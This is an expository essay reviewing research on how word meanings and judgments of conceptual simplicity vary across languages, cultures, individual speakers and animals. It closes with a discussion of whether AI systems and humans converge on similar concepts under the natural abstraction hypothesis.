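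If people have more than one conceptual scheme, they may not always rank the same categories as simple. A landscaper may find "tolerates salt and stays clear of the wires" an obvious category when choosing street trees, and "belongs to the maple genus" just as obvious when a new disease arrives. Two experts with different jobs may then extend a concept to new cases in the same way for one purpose but differently for another.

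## Word meanings measured across vocabularies and between speakers

Studies of color, kinship or trees cover one domain at a time, because researchers have to choose which color chips, relatives or tree cards to ask about. Researchers can now compare much larger parts of vocabularies by analyzing how people use words in text. They can also ask hundreds of people with no special training about the same ordinary word, to see how much its meaning varies among speakers of one language.

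### Comparing words by their neighbors in text

A computer can record which words people use near "dog" in text. Some programs turn these records into *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, one for each word. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists, so "dog" has a list close to that of "cat" and far from that of "thirty".

The embedding of a French word can't be compared directly with that of an English word, so researchers compare each word's relations to its neighbors. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) did this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings based on each language's Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with French *beau*, they found the 100 closest neighbors of "beautiful" within their list of meanings, translated these into French, and checked how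 close each translation was to *beau*. The correlation between the English and French similarities measures how well the two words align. The researchers then repeated the process starting from French and averaged the two results.

"Beautiful" and *beau* align poorly. In English, the similarity of "beautiful" is 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". The corresponding French figures are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The closest of the three is "colourful" in English but "love" in French, and the correlation for these three neighbors alone is only about 0.16.

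Thompson and colleagues compared English embeddings from two different collections of text and got an average alignment of 0.53. That is a fairer standard for judging the scores between languages than a perfect score of 1.

### Which meanings align best

Thompson and colleagues found that words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. Universalists might expect the best alignment for things that everyone can see and touch, but "food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, while "feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12. Verbs, prepositions and conjunctions aligned less well than other parts of speech. A word's concreteness had no detectable effect on its alignment.

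Their explanation is that numbers, times and relatives form tightly organized systems. In every language whose speakers count in tens, "five" is related to "ten" in the same way. The measure may also contribute. The 100 nearest neighbors of "five" include a tight group of other numbers and many words that have little to do with it, and most languages will share that contrast. If the neighbors of "branch" are all about equally close to it, small differences between languages will lower its score much more.

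Languages also aligned better if their speakers had similar cultures, which Thompson and colleagues measured with 92 non-linguistic traits, even after controlling for geographic distance and shared ancestry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, and weakest for words about motion, basic actions, emotion and thought.

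These results favor relativists, since random errors would not follow cultural lines. But an earlier study by Youn and colleagues found no effect of culture or geography. They looked at which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian *hét*. Thompson and colleagues also found no link with culture when they used a measure of this kind, but it was much worse than their own measure at predicting how similar people judge Dutch words and their English translations to be.

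### Similarity within topics and between them

Languages may group words into similar topics but connect those topics differently. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) tested this with 35 languages in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They sorted words into clusters such as astronomy and religion, then compared languages on the distances between words in the same cluster (such as "earth" and "sun") and between words in different clusters (such as "sun" and "deity").

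The study used Wikipedia and 38,500 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Native speakers of each of the 35 languages wrote an equal number of the essays, all in English and on the same 28 topics. The essays therefore didn't need to be translated, which is a strength of the study.

Distances between words were more similar across languages when the words belonged to the same cluster than when they belonged to different ones. With ten clusters, the correlation between languages was higher within clusters by an average of 0.038 for Wikipedia and 0.058 for the essays. In the essays, the difference went the same way for all 595 pairs of languages. The difference grew when the researchers divided the words into more clusters. The pattern is very consistent, but it is small with ten clusters. Lewis and colleagues conclude that faithful word-by-word translation is impossible,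 which seems far too strong.

Unlike Thompson and colleagues, they found that concrete words vary less across languages than abstract ones. They attribute the disagreement to using a larger sample of words and comparing each word with all the others rather than with 100 neighbors. When they divided words into ten levels of concreteness, the correlation between concreteness and similarity across languages was about 0.8. But this correlation is between ten averages, so concreteness may still be a poor predictor of how much any particular word varies.

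### What text can miss or create

Text-based measures can miss differences in what words apply to. A word that covers only a father's sister could appear near almost the same words as English "aunt" does, such as "uncle", "cousin" and "visit". It would then align well with "aunt" although it applies to fewer people. The high scores for kinship terms are therefore compatible with all the variety in kinship systems.

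The measures can also show differences where people's concepts are the same. Hungarian *hét* aligns less well with "seven" because it also means "week", although Hungarian speakers don't confuse the two. People in two countries may have the same concept of a dog but write about dogs in different contexts, perhaps hunting in one and apartments in the other. Conversely, many Wikipedia articles are translated from other languages, which could make vocabularies look more alike than they are.

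Thompson and colleagues checked their scores against people's ratings of 201 pairs of Dutch and English words. The correlation was 0.33, so the scores accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they averaged over 15 domains. The method is therefore more reliable for domains than for single words, so an alignment of 0.12 for "feather" is not good evidence that people think of feathers differently.

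### Naming containers and judging their similarity

To test more directly whether people who name things differently also think of them differently, researchers can ask them to name a set of objects and judge how similar the objects are. In 1999, Barbara Malt and four colleagues asked speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish to name 60 household containers and sort them by similarity.

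Speakers of the three languages named the containers very differently. English speakers used seven main names, and "jar", "bottle" and "container" covered most of the objects. Chinese speakers used five, and one of them, *píng*, covered 40 of the 60. Spanish speakers used fifteen. Yet the three groups agreed much more about which containers were similar than about which ones shared a name.

It would therefore have been a mistake to infer from the names that Chinese speakers see little difference between a jar and a bottle. In *How thought is mapped into words*, Malt and Majid (2013) criticize the common practice of using one language's words, usually English, to identify concepts that people everywhere supposedly share. English speakers use "on" both for a plate on a table and for clothes on a line, while Dutch speakers use *op* for the plate and *aan* for the clothes. English speakers can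 presumably still see that the clothes are less secure than the plate.

The container study supports the universalist view, because it suggests that people share a sense of similarity that isn't apparent from their vocabularies. But this shared sense did not determine how they named the containers. Speakers of all three languages might agree about which familiar containers a new kind most resembled and still extend their words to it differently.

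### How many concepts of a penguin people have

People who speak the same language may also differ in how they judge similarity. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online work platform. Half answered questions about ten animals, such as finches, penguins and whales, and the other half about ten politicians, such as Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump.

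Each participant was assigned one animal or politician, so about 90 people answered questions about each. Someone assigned "finch" had to say, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The other nine animals make 36 pairs, and each pair came up twice. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so their answers were fairly stable, at least within one session.

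The researchers then looked for groups of people who answered alike. They needed enough groups to explain the answers, but not so many that each person had their own, which would explain nothing. To strike this balance, they used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which treats participants like diners choosing tables. If *n* people are already seated, the next one joins a table of *x* people with probability *x* ÷ (*n* + 1), or starts a new table with probability 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The model combines these probabilities, which favor large groups, with a measure of how well each grouping predicts the answers, allowing for the fact that individual participants answer inconsistently.

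The model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The lowest figures are less striking than they look, because the seating rule alone would produce about five groups on average for 90 people, without any answers. But Marti and colleagues got similar results when they dropped the preference for fewer groups, which suggests that the answers influenced the results more than the rule did.

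To estimate how many variants exist in the whole population, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, the estimate is approximately

*S* + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂),

where *S* is the number of groups found, *f*₁ the number with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If many groups have only one member, there are probably others that the sample missed. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and concluded that there are at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns.

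This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the grouping. Suppose a sample contains ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members. The basic formula gives a total of 14. If one of the two pairs splits up, there are eleven groups, six with one member and one with two, and the estimate rises to 29. A couple of people who misunderstood the task could have the same effect.

### How often two people agree

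Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. They take this to mean that two randomly chosen people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical judgment. This interpretation can't be right if agreement simply means giving the same answer.

If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, the chance that two random people match is

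*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

When a question has two possible answers, the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same one is at least 50%. Duan and Lupyan mention that 55% of participants found a seal more similar to a penguin than to a whale, so two people would match on this question 50.5% of the time. If 80% chose the same answer, two people would match 68% of the time.

Simple matching therefore cannot average 33%, even allowing for a tiny correction for small samples. It could average 50% only if people split evenly on nearly every question, but the study's results include questions on which almost everyone agreed. The article gives no formula for the figure, which may be a correlation or include a correction for chance. For instance, if 0% stands for matching by chance and 100% for perfect agreement, 50% would mean that people matched 75% of the time, which is a much less dramatic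 result.

The chance that two people belong to the same group in the model is a separate figure that does not have this problem. It was 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the co-author Celeste Kidd puts it at around 12% for penguins. But any faults in the grouping also affect this figure, and people in different groups may still give the same answers to most questions.

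Participants also guessed, for each answer, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone gave. This is probably the study's most reliable result, because it doesn't depend on the model or on the puzzling 50%. Some of the rarest answers may have been slips, though. Someone who clicks "whale" by mistake will expect most people to agree with the answer they meant to give.

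### Whether the variants are different concepts

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about whether 105 adjectives applied to the same animals or politicians. They again found several groups for each word, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

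Someone who denies that seals are graceful may have an unusual concept of a seal, or a stricter standard for "graceful", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. People may also know different facts. Kidd suggests that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy because they have never lifted one. As one would expect from Davidson's argument, the answers alone don't show whether people differ in their concepts or their beliefs.

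The differences may also reflect how people judge similarity in general more than how they think of penguins or seals in particular. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked people to compare an animal, such as a lion, with one from the same biological class, such as a horse, and with one linked to it in some other way, such as an alligator. Some people relied on biological class much more than others. In a second experiment, with 80 people, those who preferred biological class for animals also tended to find a train more similar to a motorcycle than to a platform. The correlation was 0.33, so this general preference explains only part of the difference between people. But a study that counts variants one word at a time will count the same preference again for every word.

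If the preference is a matter of degree, there may also be no definite number of variants. For example, we can sort people by height into five groups or fifteen, but that does not mean there are exactly that many kinds of height.

Despite these differences, people almost certainly agree about which birds are penguins. They disagree more often about borderline cases. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov varied the width and depth of drawings of vessels and found that people differed in where they divided cups from bowls. Such disagreements can matter in practice. Duan and Lupyan describe a study of a US government survey question that asked whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half of the respondents counted only puffs they had inhaled, while the rest counted all puffs. About 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% counted a cigarette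 after a single puff.

### Communicating without the same concepts

People can understand each other even when their concepts differ this much. The usual explanation is that members of a community grow up in similar surroundings and correct each other's use of words, so their concepts become similar enough. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, doubt that successful communication requires similar concepts. They distinguish *agreement*, which means having the same concept, from *compatibility*, which means having concepts that don't conflict in the situation at hand.

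Suppose two zookeepers are talking about penguins. One thinks of them mainly as birds and the other mainly as swimmers. When the first says a penguin has escaped, the second knows what to look for, so their different concepts cause no trouble. The difference may matter only if the zoo's director tells them to house a new animal with "whatever is most like it".

Kabbach and Herbelot explored the idea with word embeddings from different collections of text, which stood in for speakers with different experience. To simulate coordination, they selected which of its dimensions each model would use. Two models could often become more alike in overall structure by using dimensions that did not correlate with each other, so differences in background sometimes helped. However, making the models better at matching people's similarity ratings for particular word pairs did not consistently make their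 overall structures more alike. This suggests that two people could agree about every word in a conversation without having similar conceptual schemes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models never had a conversation.

Differences between people do seem to hinder communication somewhat. In Duan and Lupyan's third experiment, one person in each pair had to direct the other to the right item, and pairs with different preferences for biological class were less likely to succeed. In ordinary conversation, people can often ask what the other person means, but someone filling in a survey about cigarettes usually can't.

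### Differences within and between languages

Thompson and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of how much two English speakers differ and how much an English speaker and a Chinese speaker differ. "Dog" has an average alignment of 0.37 between languages, while English words average 0.53 between two collections of English text. Much of the apparent distance between languages therefore also appears within English. But the English figure compares collections of text rather than people, and it averages over all the words, not just "dog".

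In *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures*, Ke and De Deyne (2024) compared people more directly by asking 83 native English speakers and 69 native Chinese speakers at the University of Melbourne to rate how strongly 42 English nouns were associated with other words. For every noun, people's ratings tended to be closer to their own language group's average than to the other group's, although the evidence was weak for two nouns.

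The groups still overlapped a lot. When Ke and De Deyne sorted people by their ratings, 13 of the nouns produced one cluster each. The other 29 produced 64 clusters, 41 of which showed at least slight evidence of containing more speakers of one language than the other. For "satire", one cluster stressed comedy and another stressed cruelty. English speakers made up 68% of the first and Chinese speakers 75% of the second, so language affected how people understood the word, but many understood it more like speakers of the other language.

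The study can't show whether people who speak only Chinese have different concepts, because all the words were English. Chinese speakers with larger English vocabularies gave ratings closer to those of native speakers, so some of the differences may reflect incomplete learning of English. The participants were also students at one university, and differences between people in Melbourne and rural China could be much larger.

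Ke and De Deyne drew participants from two language groups but found an average of only 1.83 clusters per noun, far fewer than Marti and colleagues. They suggest that the difference arose because Marti and colleagues had 1,000 participants in their second experiment. But each participant rated only two of the twenty words, so about 100 people rated each word, compared with 124 people in Ke and De Deyne's cluster analysis. Their other explanations are more plausible, namely that Marti and colleagues recruited a more varied group of people online and didn't adjust for personal answering habits, such as a tendency to say yes.

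The number of variants of a concept therefore depends so heavily on the method that comparing counts from different studies makes little sense. Whether the differences between languages or between individual speakers are larger also seems to depend on what researchers measure. For the best examples of basic colors, speakers of the same language differ more from one another than the averages for different languages do. For the names of containers, the differences between languages are large.

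## Direct tests of a shared human sense of simplicity

People who classify things differently may still find the same things simple. Psychologists have tested this directly by measuring how easily people learn a rule, spot an odd shape or repeat a rhythm. The results bear on whether people share primitives, whether they share a preference for short descriptions, and whether they rank categories by simplicity in the same order.

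### Six types of category

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied the categories one can make from three yes-or-no features. Three features give eight kinds of object, and there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight to form a category. Many of these categories differ only in which feature plays which part in the rule, as with "has a handle" and "has a lid". If we treat such categories as equivalent, only six types remain. The table illustrates the six types with vessels that differ in whether they are clay, have a handle and have a lid.

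| Type | Example | Formula length according to Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| I | Has a handle | 1 |
| II | Clay with a handle, or not clay and without a handle | 4 |
| III | Has a lid and a handle, or has no lid and is clay | 6 |
| IV | Has at least two of the three features | 6 |
| V | Clay, unless it has both a handle and a lid, or not clay but with both | 6 |
| VI | Has an odd number of the three features | 10 |

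Shepard and his colleagues found that people learned Type I most easily and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that the difficulty of a category depends on the length of the shortest logical formula for it. He measured length as the visitor did in the "dax" example, counting one symbol for each mention of a feature and ignoring "and", "or" and "not". The lengths he gave match the order of difficulty exactly.

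Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. He showed 215 people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the shape and number of their nuclei. For each invented species, participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study all the examples and non-examples. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

People made more mistakes when the formula was longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, even though a category and its opposite have formulas of the same length. Together, the two effects accounted for about half of the variation in performance.

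Formula length matches the difficulty of the original six types less closely than it first appears. Feldman found his formulas by approximate methods, and shorter ones exist for at least two types. The table's description of Type III uses only four mentions of features, not six. Type IV needs only five: "clay with a handle or a lid, or anything with both a handle and a lid". Types II and III then tie at four, so formula length can't explain why people found Type II easier. The trend across the 41 types rests on many more cases, although some of those formulas may also be too long.

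Feldman concluded that difficulty reflects intrinsic mathematical complexity rather than a peculiarly human bias. But the length of a formula depends on which operations it can use without adding to its length. If "exactly one of" were also such an operation, Type VI would take only three mentions of a feature, fewer than Type IV. Since people find Type VI the hardest, they probably can't use that operation so easily.

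The results are therefore good evidence that people prefer short descriptions, and some evidence about which logical operations they use. They provide little evidence about whether people share basic features, because Feldman supplied the features and assigned them to rules at random. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted kind of concept. Few everyday concepts come with a ready-made list of yes-or-no features.

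### Where the order of difficulty changes

Later experiments have cast doubt on the advantage of Type II over Type IV. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, found no such advantage when the objects were harder to separate into features.

*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes several online experiments with people in the United States. In one, 200 people each tried to learn a category of Type I, II, IV or VI. Everyone given Type I mastered it, compared with 73% for Type II, 56% for Type IV and 45% for Type VI. But error rates for Types II and IV fell at about the same speed. In another experiment, paying people more made little difference to how well they learned.

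Some laboratory studies had also found little or no advantage for Type II. Kurtz and his colleagues have argued that the advantage depends on how strongly the instructions emphasize verbal rules. This makes sense because the members of a Type IV category resemble one another, so people who go by overall resemblance should find Type IV natural, while people who look for a rule may do better with Type II.

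People therefore seem to agree about the easiest and hardest types, but the order of the types in between can change with the instructions and the objects. The online participants all lived in the United States, so their results can't show whether people elsewhere would agree even about the extremes.

### Predicting sequences on an octagon

In *The language of geometry*, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested description length on people with very different schooling. Participants watched a dot appear at one location after another, among eight arranged in an octagon, and had to guess where it would appear next.

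The researchers measured the length of each sequence's description in a language with primitives for steps around the octagon and for symmetries, such as reflections, and an operation for repeating instructions. Going around the octagon one step at a time had a description length of 5. Drawing a square and then a second square one place further on had a length of 8, and irregular sequences had a length of 16.

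French adults guessed wrongly 2.5% of the time when the dot simply went around the octagon, and 23.5% of the time when it drew two squares. But length did not fully predict errors. A sequence that repeatedly went two steps forward and one step back had a length of only 7, but people made slightly more errors on it than on the two squares.

The study also included 14 Munduruku teenagers and adults from the Amazon, whose language has few words for numbers and shapes. In a poster, *Fast Comprehension of embedded geometrical Primitives and Rules*, Amalric (2016) reported that Munduruku adults without schooling did better than French five-year-olds. Both groups detected simple rotations and reflections but found point symmetry, which moves the dot to the opposite side of the octagon, harder than French adults did.

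This is more direct evidence for shared primitives than the amoeba experiments, because participants had to discover the rotations and reflections themselves. It also suggests that people can use a geometric primitive without having a word for it. But people don't necessarily find every primitive equally simple, as the difference in point symmetry shows. The Munduruku sample was small. The researchers also chose the primitives, and thought their list was still incomplete.

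### Finding the odd shape out

Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, investigated whether people see some shapes as simpler than others. Participants looked at six four-sided figures and had to find the one with a different shape. Five had the same shape but different sizes and orientations. In the sixth, the researchers had moved one corner by a fixed distance. They used eleven basic shapes, ranging from squares and rectangles to a figure with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles.

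About 600 French adults took part. Their error rates ranged from 7% to 42% depending on the shape, according to *Perception des quadrilatères et singularité de l’espèce humaine en géométrie* (Dehaene, 2024), a lecture by one of the researchers. Guessing would produce errors 83% of the time. People generally made fewer errors with more regular shapes. Another 48 people rated how complex the shapes were, and their ratings closely matched the error rates.

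The researchers also tested 22 Himba adults in Namibia, who had little or no formal education and whose language has a word for "circle" but only descriptive phrases for "square" and "triangle". The Himba also tended to do better with regular shapes, but the effect was smaller. French adults' error rates accounted for 55% of the variation between shapes in the Himba results and 73% in the results of 28 French preschoolers. The Himba had particular trouble with the rhombus, although it is fairly regular.

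Baboons did not show the same pattern. Twenty of the 26 animals completed the training. The Collège de France (2021) reported that these baboons still chose wrongly half the time after more than 8,000 trials, and learned no faster with squares than with other shapes. However, different baboons tended to have trouble with the same shapes, so they seemed to share an order of difficulty that differed from the human one.

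To explain the difference, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues compared two models. A neural network trained to recognize objects in photographs predicted the baboons' errors well. The other model, which they called symbolic, lists whether a shape has properties such as right angles, parallel sides and equal sides, then counts how many of these change when a corner moves. Moving a corner of a square removes several of these properties, while an irregular figure has none of them to begin with. The symbolic model predicted French adults' errors well, but the Himba and the preschoolers seemed to use a mixture of both strategies.

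Experience with buildings and manufactured objects might explain why French adults are so good with squares. Dehaene replies that the baboons' surroundings arguably contained more straight edges and right angles than those of the Himba. He also notes that training the neural network to label the shapes did not make it behave like a human. These are reasonable replies to the claim that experience alone separates humans from baboons, but weaker ones to the claim that experience explains the differences between the Himba and the French.

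A larger study of children makes familiarity look more important. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking*, tested 528 French children aged four to eight. The children did much better with squares and rectangles than with other shapes. Among five- and six-year-olds, error rates were below 47% for those two shapes and at least 64% for the rest. When the researchers excluded squares and rectangles from the analysis, they found no reliable link between regularity and errors in any grade, although the oldest children showed a hint of one.

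The symbolic model also predicted children's errors better as they moved up through school, while the neural network predicted them about equally well from kindergarten on. Morfoisse and colleagues suggest that children may first master the regular shapes they often see and only later extend that understanding to other shapes. Four years of violin lessons made no detectable difference.

These experiments support a shared ranking at one end, where squares and rectangles stand out, but give much less support for a shared ranking of all eleven shapes. The task measures simplicity only indirectly, because the results also depend on how much moving a corner changes the shape.

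### What monkeys and crows have in common with people

*Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys* (Li, Boni and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that only humans use geometric properties. The paper reanalyzes the intruder task trial by trial instead of averaging the results for each shape. In this analysis, the symbolic model predicted the baboons' choices about as well as the preschoolers', and it predicted Himba adults' choices most strongly.

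They also ran a new task in which monkeys, preschoolers, American adults and Tsimane' adults from Bolivia saw one shape and had to pick the matching shape from two options. Geometric properties again helped predict the choices of both monkeys and humans.

Li and colleagues question whether anyone in these tasks was mentally listing properties. A square keeps its right angles and parallel sides when rotated, so anyone who recognizes a rotated square as the same shape will seem to be using such a list. To test this explanation, they rotated all the shapes in the intruder task to the same orientation before giving them to a neural network. The network's measure of similarity, which involved no list of properties, predicted people's choices nearly as well as the symbolic model did.

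The symbolic model still explained a little more than the network did, but this was true of monkeys as well as people. When both monkeys and preschoolers saw turned shapes, the preschoolers relied on geometric properties considerably more. Li and colleagues instead emphasize a less convincing comparison, in which monkeys relied on these properties more with turned shapes than preschoolers did with upright ones.

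Crows also seem to notice regularity. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* reports that they found intruders more easily among more regular shapes, although they did worse than humans. Like the Himba, they had trouble with the rhombus. The crows had to meet a stricter standard in training than the baboons, and their intruder shapes had a corner moved further out of place, so the baboons may have failed partly because their version of the task was harder.

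If other animals share some of this sensitivity, people everywhere are more likely to share it too. But the evidence for shared primitives becomes weaker, because a list of properties and a mental picture that one can rotate may produce almost the same order of difficulty. Two people could agree about which shapes are simple while representing them quite differently.

### Rhythms that listeners expect

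The most extensive cross-cultural test concerns rhythm. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) studied 39 groups of people in 15 countries, including students, villagers, musicians and dancers. Each trial began with a random rhythm, a repeating cycle of three clicks. The intervals between clicks added up to two seconds, and none was shorter than 0.3 seconds.

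Participants tapped along with a random rhythm. The computer then played back what they had tapped, and they tapped along with that. After five rounds, the rhythm had usually shifted toward one the listener found more natural. For example, if the first intervals were 450, 620 and 930 milliseconds, a listener who expects the third interval to be twice as long as each of the others might tap 470, 580 and 950, and later come close to 500, 500 and 1,000.

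The method is like a game of telephone that each person plays alone. Each repetition combines what the person heard with what they expected, and their expectations bias it in the same direction each time. If people combine the two according to Bayes' rule and their expectations stay fixed, how often each rhythm appears after many trials reflects how strongly they expect it. Clumsy tapping could distort the results, but in the United States, non-musicians produced patterns similar to those of musicians, who tapped much more precisely.

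In all 39 groups, the final rhythms clustered near ratios of small whole numbers. Every group had clusters at 1:1:1 (three equal intervals) and 1:1:2. The method did not guarantee this result, since it would also have revealed a group with no preferred rhythms or with quite different ones.

The other preferred rhythms varied. The ratio 3:3:2 was most prominent among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali, and it appeared in 46% of the excerpts researchers recorded from their repertoire. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana favored 2:2:3, which is common in their music. Tsimane' participants showed no cluster at either 3:3:2 or 2:2:1, while San musicians in Botswana had clusters at both.

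Exposure to music seems to matter more than training or language. Musicians who played Western music had much the same expectations as students in the same country who were not musicians. But students, local musicians and dancers in Mali had clearly different expectations, although they spoke nearly the same languages.

It is hard to say what makes a ratio simple. For example, Malian drummers' responses included a cluster at 7:2:3, which some of the drummers recognized as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka. This ratio looks complicated, but the rhythm can be built from twelve equal pulses in groups of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3, with the first three groups making up the long interval. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that people may favor rhythms they can build from a steady pulse, rather than small ratios as such.

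This is the best evidence for a partly shared ranking, because groups with very different musical backgrounds all favored 1:1:1 and 1:1:2. Listeners may have learned these ratios from music that has them for another reason, such as the regular way people move, so the result does not establish that the preference is innate. Beyond the simplest rhythms, the ranking depends heavily on what people have heard.

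### Exact number as a possible primitive

Counting may be a primitive that not all people share. O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi (2021) argue that the concept of exact number is not innate. Kroupin, Davis and Henrich (2025), in *Beyond Newton*, likewise list numeracy and literacy among the abilities that are clearly not universal.

If people have to learn the concept of exact number, learning it could greatly affect which categories seem simple to them. "Necklaces with exactly seventeen beads" is a short description for someone who can count, but someone who can't would have to keep a sample necklace and match the beads one by one. Type VI in the table is a smaller example, since "has an odd number of the three features" is short only for someone who already has the idea of odd numbers.

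The agreement about shapes and rhythms doesn't require counting. A person can feel that one interval lasts twice as long as another without knowing any number words, and can recognize a square without counting its sides. People may therefore share some primitives for space and time but not for number.

A universalist could reply that anyone can learn to count, so everyone must at least have what is needed to build the concept of exact number. This is a good argument that people start with shared primitives. But adults extend a concept using the primitives they have by then, and a learned primitive can change which extension seems simplest.

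However, poor numeracy is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who cannot do arithmetic may still understand that adding a bead to a necklace changes the number of beads. The Munduruku used geometric rules for which their language has few words, so a lack of number words would not by itself prove that people lack the concept of number.

### Generalizing from a few populations

Kroupin and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists tend to assume that what they find in one population holds for everyone. They call this assumption the *Newtonian principle*, after Newton's universal laws. They think it has survived half a century of criticism because it gives researchers an easy rule for deciding which findings are general enough to matter, which is to count only what is true of all humans. Researchers need some such rule because one person's quirks are not a suitable subject for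 a general science.

Kroupin and colleagues use the example of research on executive functions, the skills people use to resist impulses and switch between rules. They cite a 2020 review that found only 26 cross-cultural studies since 2006. Of these, 23 were limited to large cities in countries with compulsory schooling, and none included people without access to formal schooling. This gap is serious because laboratory tasks resemble school tests, which are unfamiliar to many people.

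Kroupin and colleagues propose that researchers study *articulations*, each a feature of the mind together with the environments in which it develops. A researcher would have to state whether a finding should hold in all human environments or only in some, such as those with schools. They accept that some universals, such as the basic mechanisms of vision, are well established.

The rhythm study comes close to this ideal. It supports the claim that people in very different musical environments expect 1:1:2, and the narrower claim that people expect 3:3:2 in places where they grow up hearing it. The geometry experiments support a cautious generalization about squares and rectangles, but the Himba and Munduruku samples were small. Among the six category types, the advantage of Type II might depend on schooling that teaches people to look for verbal rules. Comparing schooled and unschooled adults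 from the same community would test this.

The proposal's weakness is that researchers can nearly always find some difference in environment to explain a surprising result after the fact. It will help only if they say in advance which environments should matter.

Testing people in many countries is also not enough if they are all students. Jacoby and colleagues included university students from eight countries on five continents. These students had more similar expectations about rhythm than other groups from the same countries did, and they resembled American students. Testing only them would have missed much of the variation.

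## AI systems compared with the range of human schemes

People agree about some of the simplest shapes and rhythms, but much less about other things. An AI system could therefore disagree with someone about how to classify a thing and still differ from that person no more than other people do. To show that a system's concepts are alien, researchers have to show that they fall outside the range of human variation. Many comparisons of AI systems with people can't show this, because they don't measure how far people differ from one another.

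### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that many different minds, human and artificial, will converge on similar concepts because of how the world is structured. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most details but keeps what is useful for prediction. *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise drowns out the effects of those movements before they reach it. It does need to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, as would almost anything else that had to deal with the cat.

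Chan and his co-authors break the hypothesis into narrower claims, including that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions and that these abstractions form a roughly discrete set. If the set were not roughly discrete, one system might track how fast a gear turns and another some mixture of its speed and temperature, with endless possible mixtures.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts. But some features appear in one network but not another, and networks with the same design have learned different representations even when trained on the same data in the same order.

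### The argument from culture

Cultural differences provide one of the main arguments against the hypothesis that people and AI systems converge on the same concepts. Any two people have much the same brains, senses and needs, while an AI system may share none of these. If even people arrive at different concepts, such convergence seems much less likely.

One reply uses John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. In the stronger version, there is one natural set of concepts for every mind to find. In the weaker version, there is a limited stock of useful concepts, and minds choose from it according to their tools, goals and knowledge. Polynesian navigators used concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow, but both may have drawn on the same stock. Cultural differences count heavily against the stronger version but much less against the weaker one.

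The weaker version fits the human evidence better. Languages have hundreds of different kinship systems, for example, but these are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But the weaker version also guarantees less. If someone wants an AI system to apply "aunt" or "death" to new cases as she would, the system has to both have her concept and choose it over the others it has.

Wentworth replies that people form concepts of what they encounter. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but if they move somewhere snowy, they immediately recognize it as a distinct thing. They lacked the concept because they had no experience of snow, not because they divide the world differently. Cultures agree about many species of bird and mammal, which supports him. But people can recognize the same thing and still disagree about what to group it with, as the Karam and zoologists do about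 the cassowary.

Chan and colleagues add that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence that all minds will converge, and that psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against convergence. This seems right, since two people may agree because they have the same kind of eyes, but if they disagree despite that similarity, something else matters too.

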